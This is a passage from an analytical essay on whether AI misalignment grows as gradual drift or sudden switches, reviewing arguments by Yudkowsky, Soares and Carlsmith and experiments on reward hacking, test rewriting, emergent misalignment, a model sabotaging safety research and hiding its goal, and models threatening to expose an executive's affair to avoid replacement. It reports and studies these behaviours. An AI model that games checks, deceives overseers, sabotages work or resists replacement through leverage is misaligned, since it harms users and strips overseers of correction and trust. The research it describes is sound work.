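He and Yudkowsky develop this answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They argue that behaving nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice. If an AI had exactly the right concern for people but gave it a weight of one in a million, people might get a millionth of the universe, whereas an AI with a strong concern for something slightly different might give them nothing they wanted. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for ever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise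 for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. The AI's other preferences would also interfere, for example by leading it to alter the people it was preserving.

Christiano's argument is about how strongly an AI cares, while Yudkowsky and Soares's is about what it cares about. The human case suggests that what an AI cares about matters more. Parents love their children intensely, but even stronger love wouldn't make most of them insist on DNA if something better came along. Christiano's figures show that even a very weak concern could save lives if it were of roughly the right kind. The nematode and wish examples show that a concern can be of the wrong kind, but they are only possibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't predictions. Nobody has shown what share of the ways an AI could care about people would end badly.

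Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that developers need not load every human value into an AI separately, because an AI could in principle aim to do what people mean. They doubt that current training can produce this aim, and they think it matters more that an AI lets people correct it.

### Why rules about actions may tolerate more error

Carlsmith starts from a similar priority and is more hopeful. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI which optimises the distant future extremely hard needs almost exactly the right values. But he doesn't want anyone to build such an AI, because even one with perfect values would have reason to take control to do more good. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, whatever those actions would achieve.

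Rules of this sort work as filters. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest statement possible. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still refuse to lie to gain power, just as two people who disagree about unusual cases of honesty can both be trustworthy in a crisis. He compares this to recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, which requires a much less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible.

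The Catholic Church's ban on the pill is a human parallel. A couple who want sex without more children, but who obey the Church, won't take the pill when it becomes available. They have the same drives as other couples, but the rule stops them from switching. However, the Church does allow couples to avoid pregnancy by having sex only on infertile days, and many Catholics use contraceptives despite the ban.

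Carlsmith concedes that AI could get around its rules in both of these ways. An AI forbidden to lie might find a way to take power without technically lying, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The problem gets worse as the AI considers more plans. Suppose its filter misses one harmful plan in a thousand. If the AI considers ten harmful plans, there is about a 1% chance that at least one gets through. If it considers a million, about a thousand get through, and the AI may pick the one that best serves its goal.

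The rule can also carry too little weight, so that the AI breaks it when the stakes are high. Making the rule absolute could produce an AI obsessed with minimising the chance that anything it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith therefore wants strong but limited weights, which developers would have to get roughly right. Companies will also want some AI systems to pursue goals over years, such as making money, and the rules will obstruct those goals. A commenter on his essay doubts that training would make an AI deeply committed to the rules. The commenter thinks people keep to their principles largely because they want to think well of themselves, whereas AI training mostly rewards results.

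Carlsmith's argument answers the small-angle reading better than the regime-change reading. If nobody is maximising honesty, a slightly wrong idea of it ("schmonesty") does limited harm. But a new option could be a case in which the two differ. He thinks examples such as condoms show that new technology will reveal differences between an AI's ideal world and ours, but not that the AI will stop accepting correction. That distinction is fair, but someone still has to check that the rules hold when the AI first has a real chance to break them.

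He admits that this could be very hard. Developers can't test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world. The AI might also have behaved well only to gain their trust, which worries him more than any other part of the problem. He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help find safer methods before anyone builds a superintelligence. He writes that relying on a superintelligence with strange, poorly understood drives would be "extremely scary".

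### Testing for an error and testing for a switch

If the small-angle reading is right, developers should measure small errors precisely on familiar tasks and repeat the measurements with each new model. They should also expect harm to grow faster than the error, as it did for the users with business plans.

If the regime-change reading is right, developers should look for options that would satisfy the AI's likely proxies without helping anyone, and offer them to it in a safe setting. The company with the assistant could have invented users with long histories and checked whether any of them ever launched a plan. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith discusses tricking an AI into believing it has a dangerous opportunity. He warns that a clever AI may see through this, and that some opportunities would be very hard to fake, such as those that depend on technology nobody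 has invented.

Testers can also hold some situations back from training. Carlsmith imagines an AI that developers have trained not to press a button that would give it more computing power, but that has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. If it doesn't press the button the first time it meets fans of three other teams, it very probably won't press it when it meets Dolphins fans either, provided it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The method works because fans of different teams are much alike, but a real chance to seize power may be unlike anything in the tests.

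Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difference decisive. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they write that an AI that people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, because only the second correctly believes it has that option. But people sometimes predict behaviour in situations they have never observed. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Whether researchers can make similar predictions about an AI depends on how well they can come to understand it.

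### Widening options in stages

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world, but now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. It releases these systems one after another so that it can apply lessons from each to the next. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI hasn't made clear what it means by "continuous" and that its plan relies on unproven assumptions. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* shares Kraus's doubt about the sharp break that Yudkowsky and Soares expect between ordinary AI and superintelligence.

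Behaviour may change suddenly even if capability grows continuously. The assistant's memory could improve a little each month, and the assistant would still switch to endless planning in the first month that doing so earned more than 8. Increasing capability in small stages helps people detect gradual drift, because each stage adds a data point to the trend. Small stages help against a sudden switch only if people are still watching when the new option appears, and the same is true of frequent correction.

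Carlsmith recommends that developers avoid making an AI more capable and giving it dangerous options at the same time. He would have them raise its capability while it has no such options, test it again, and only then widen what it can do. By analogy, he says that giving a kind person a chance to rob you is safer if you don't first give them a drug that greatly increases their intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that greater intelligence brings new options by itself. The two steps are therefore easier to separate for tools that people give the AI, such as a memory or a bank account, than for plans it thinks of.

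### Correcting an AI between stages

The company could retrain the first assistant after each stage. Reducing its overstatement from $200 to $100 would cut users' losses from $1,000 to $250. Retraining the second assistant before it had a memory would achieve nothing, because it would have no error to correct. Once it had a memory, the company could penalise endless planning, but an assistant that still optimised only for approval would try other ways to get it.

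Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a cycle in which developers look for signs of misalignment, revise the training and repeat until they see none. They then release the system, keep monitoring it and go back a step if serious signs appear. The plan is a bet that the cycle will settle down after fairly few rounds. That is likely on the small-angle reading. On the regime-change reading, a lack of warning signs before release is weak evidence that the system is aligned, and monitoring after release matters much more. OpenAI had to make such a correction in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

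Corrections can also hide a problem. If developers train an AI against the same test they use to detect deception, it may learn to pass the test without becoming honest. Carlsmith thinks the risk is smaller, though still real, if developers keep the test out of training and use it only to check the result.

The pattern of failures over several rounds of correction would be evidence for one reading or the other. If the AI's motive is only slightly off, each round should leave smaller errors, and a new tool should bring back only a slightly larger version of an error the developers already know. If the motive is aimed at the wrong thing, old failures will stay corrected, but new tools will keep producing different ones that are just as serious.

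## What experiments on AI systems show

Experiments can show different things about gradual drift or a switch in behaviour, depending on what researchers change. They can optimise harder for the same reward, change the training data, or add an option without changing the reward. Adding an option is the closest parallel to contraception, which arrived while people's drives stayed the same. Optimising harder is more like people gaining power, and changing the training data is more like giving them different drives.

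### Optimising the same reward harder

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave AI agents nine flawed rewards across four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to Covid-19, a video game about flying a plane over a river, and insulin doses for a diabetic patient. They made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation, and measured how well each agent achieved the intended goal. Under five of the nine rewards, agents with larger networks did worse on that goal. In four of those five, performance dropped sharply at a certain network size because the agent had adopted a different strategy.

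One of the traffic rewards was for high average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small neural networks let a car join the highway by slowing the others slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 100 km/h and one is waiting to join. If letting it join slows all 21 cars to 95 km/h, the average speed is 95. If it stays stopped, the average is 2,000 ÷ 21, or about 95.2, so an agent that maximises average speed keeps it waiting. If joining slowed the traffic only to 96 km/h, the same agent would let the car in.

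Four of the nine rewards included the right aims but weighted them wrongly, which is the closest to a small error among these cases. Only one of these four led to worse results as networks grew. The other five rewards measured something different from the real aim or covered only part of the road, and four of them led to worse results. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The one harmful weighting error also produced a sharp drop, so a small error did not guarantee a gradual decline.

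These drops occurred between separate agents, each trained from scratch, and no single agent switched while in use. The drops would still have surprised a developer who moved from one size to the next. In most of the harmful cases, the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every method did little better than chance in at least one case.

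Language models can go wrong more gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the training of a model that searches for sources and answers questions. Its reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Reward and accuracy rose together at first. Then accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stayed at about 0.50, and the gap never closed. The developers doubled the maximum length in case the limit was the cause, but the collapse happened again. This model seems to have done more and more of what had always earned points, as the walker does past the peak at 163.

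*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tracks the direction in which training moves a model's internal numbers. Clean training kept a steady direction, but runs that ended in reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, turned sharply away from it. Such a turn does not rule out a constant angle of error, because the agent in the long, narrow room also turned sharply at the east wall while its angle of error stayed the same. A language model may turn for the same reason when it can no longer raise its score by doing the task better.

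Harder optimisation does not always lead a model to exploit a flaw in its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the file that stated the puzzle and the file that checked the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the check passed. Two models learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle itself, although they could have cheated throughout.

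### Changing the training data

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models worked examples before the same reinforcement learning. The examples came from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and the researchers kept every answer that passed the check, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, still hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began, so a test at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. By the end, it cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B got the same examples and training but almost never cheated.

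In sets of 2,000 examples, three smaller models began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were bad than when 5% were. One of them ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share of bad examples. Another levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were bad, and roughly half the time when 10% or 20% were.

Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which further training on a narrow bad task makes a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money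 quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

They also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. However, a pattern inside the model associated with morally questionable characters became more active with only 5% bad examples, when the behavioural tests still scored zero. Some of the apparent threshold may come from the scoring, since the grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it was bad enough, which would have left out answers that were only slightly worse.

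Researchers can adjust such patterns directly, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single pattern made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting the patterns in misaligned models returned their behaviour to nearly normal. The researchers traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination, among other things, which suggests that further training brings out a character the model had already learned to imitate.

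It is less certain how suddenly the bad behaviour appears during training. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated a similar experiment with risky financial advice and also produced misalignment, but found no internal turning point that consistently matched the change in behaviour. In their early runs, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad training no longer affected the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad training affected the model again.

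That result also gives reason to doubt other quick fixes, including one by Wang and colleagues that reduced misalignment to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret too. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports training a model on harmless tastes in art. About 5.9% of the model's coherent answers then counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code. A few such answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired a bad aim, though the 62% that Vetter and colleagues reached is harder to dismiss.

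A switch can also depend on the subject of the conversation. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described such a case to Qureshi (2026). His group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave normal advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The ordinary recipes had confined the bad behaviour to one subject without removing it, so a tester who never mentioned the sea would have missed it.

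Evans also described an experiment at Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave more widely. When researchers used it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work, and in its private reasoning it sometimes planned to hide its real goal from users. OpenAI found a milder effect in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

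Evans thinks this spread occurs because it is usually easier for a model to play a generally bad character than one that is malicious only about code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that the model learns to treat the scorer as separate from the task, and then games other scorers too. The advice experiments favour Evans's explanation, because a tendency to game scores would not lead a model to recommend bank robbery. The scorer explanation better fits the models in *Countdown-Code*, whose cheating carried over to other coding tests.

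Good behaviour may spread in the same way. OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. Its misalignment fell to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code. But this training restored a character the model already had, and creating a new one may be harder. Evans expects narrow training in ethical behaviour to carry over to other areas, but he points out that developers need a very particular kind of good behaviour and need it almost every time. If one in a thousand conversations goes badly, a billion conversations will include a million bad ones.

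### A formula that joins an angle to a threshold

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, try to predict when a language model will switch from desirable to undesirable output within a conversation. They represent the conversation so far as a vector **C**, the average of the model's internal activity across its words. They derive two more vectors, **B** and **D**, from sample desirable and undesirable phrases, respectively. If **C** · (**D** − **B**) is positive, they predict undesirable output at once. If it is negative, they predict desirable output first, and whether it lasts depends on how **B** and **D** are related.

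When the three arrows are equally long, the sign shows whether **C** is closer in angle to **D** or to **B**. Suppose **B** points at 40° and **D** at 50°. A conversation at 44° produces a desirable answer, and one at 46° an undesirable one. A conversation may turn slowly for a long time, but the output changes only when the conversation passes 45°.

The researchers tested the formula on seven older models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, using three questions such as whether the Earth is flat. In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation was the strongest predictor of an undesirable reply, while the length of the conversation made no measurable difference. This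 analysis used labels on the messages rather than the models' internal activity, so it supports the formula only indirectly.

The formula uses the angle between a conversation and two kinds of answer, whereas the small-angle reading concerns the angle between a proxy and a target. The formula therefore cannot show whether training has given a model the wrong aim, but it does describe a specific way that gradual movement inside a model can cause a sudden change in what users see.

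### Adding an option

Early evidence of this kind came from games. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran straight past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. Its abilities had carried over to the new levels without its apparent goal of getting the coin. But moving the coin did not give the agent any new way to earn its reward.

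In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems. In both versions of the experiment, the models received 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more if the code passed every test. In one version, the models could only write solutions. In the other, they could also rewrite the tests, though nobody suggested that they should.

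With that access, both models immediately began trying to rewrite the tests. Most attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answer, and the models' solutions could not pass them. From about step 10 to step 25 of training, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, and anyone who had watched only this stage would have thought they were becoming more honest. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with a line that printed a message, and from then on cheating dominated. The pattern appeared in all five repeats for each model.

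The switch also depended on how much reward the models could earn by solving problems honestly. On easier problems, the model that solved more never went back to cheating, while the weaker one did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards training at each step, both models returned to cheating sooner. Family size likewise came to depend more on the cost of a child once couples had contraception.

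These models, however, learned only from what they tried, whereas a couple who know about contraception can compare it with their other options. A successful rewrite could earn the full 3.5 points on any problem, so successful cheating earned at least as many points as honesty, even on the easy ones. The stronger model apparently stayed honest because it stopped trying to cheat before it found a method that worked. Good conduct in such a model may mean that it hasn't found the higher-scoring option, and its developers can't count on it to refuse that option later.

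This is a close parallel to contraception, but the models were small and kept learning after they gained the option to cheat. o4-mini, a stronger model with no training on the task, cheated much less often. When it produced the examples for *Countdown-Code*, it could also edit the puzzle and the checks, but nearly 99% of its passing answers were honest. It sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, so the difficulty of succeeding honestly again seems to have mattered.

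*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in gridworlds, simple puzzles on a grid, with a visible score that left out a safety aim. Without any training on the puzzles, the models scored well but did worse on the hidden aim, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the puzzle. It is hard to infer much about the models' motives from these results, because a model that ignores an aim nobody mentioned may not know about it.

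Other tests give a model the chance to do something openly harmful. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant in a fictional firm. The assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair in most runs, while others seldom did. The assistant had few other ways to avoid replacement in this scenario, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

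In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had testers pose as users who were planning violence. Johnson and Huo report that the share of harmful replies ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity, and that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies. Models can respond very differently to the same kind of request, presumably in part because their makers trained and restricted them differently.

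### Failures with no consistent aim

Both readings assume that an AI's errors have a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how far this is true. They divided a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from each other. They called the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". Suppose one robot always parks 3 metres to the left of a mark, and another parks 3 metres to the left half the time and 3 metres to the right the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

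Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science, coding and safety questions, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance between answers. Larger models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but their mistakes on the hardest questions were equally or less consistent.

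Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error as tasks got longer. A constant small error should produce the opposite pattern. If a walker drifts 1 millimetre to the left at each step and also sways at random by about 10 millimetres, the swaying accounts for 99% of the expected squared error after one step. After 10,000 steps, the drift has added up to 10 metres, while the swaying has mostly cancelled out and typically leaves the walker only 1 metre off, so it accounts for about 1%. Steady drift therefore does not seem to explain the failures they measured. A switch to a new aim does not explain them well either, because it would make a model fail in the same way each time.

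*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of the link between length and inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by comparing short and long attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still less consistent. But telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced inconsistency in most cases. Perhaps a model reasons for longer when it is already confused, and the length itself adds little inconsistency.

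A more important limit is that these tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious flaw in their rewards. The researchers expect bias from a badly chosen reward to dominate as models become more capable. In replies to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, members of the team agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and explained that they had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts. The finding is therefore good evidence that many failures on long tasks are accidents, but we can learn little from it about what a model does when its reward favours the wrong thing.

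### Applying the four tests

| Test | Harder optimisation | Changed training data | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The true aim suffered under five of nine flawed rewards | Bad examples led some models to cheat instead of solving puzzles | Two small models gave up honest solutions on hard problems |
| Shape | Sharp in four of the five, gradual in some other cases | Internal changes began before bad behaviour appeared | A clear switch after a spell of honesty |
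| Breadth | Usually one strategy | Sometimes many unrelated subjects | One task |
| Growth | Larger networks often did worse | Larger models were not reliably safer | Honest success mattered, but the models were all small |

The added option fits the regime-change reading best on *direction* and *shape*, as contraception did. Harder optimisation produced both gradual declines and sharp drops, even from similar kinds of flaw, as the example of the narrow room suggests it would.

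The biggest difference between the AI results and the human record is how far the failures spread to other behaviour. Couples who had fewer children still cared for the ones they had, whereas some models that learned one bad habit also began giving malicious advice or sabotaging research. These results show that a language model can fail as broadly as Soares expects, but the failures followed training on bad examples or rewards for cheating, not a rise in ability.

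There is less evidence on *growth*. Evans says bigger models do not avoid emergent misalignment and can do more harm when it occurs. His group also found a slight bias in Claude, a model in ordinary use. It gave a lower chance of the AI investment bubble bursting when users said they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Developers can measure an error like this today, and the same bias would do far more harm in a system that managed pension funds than in one that answers questions.
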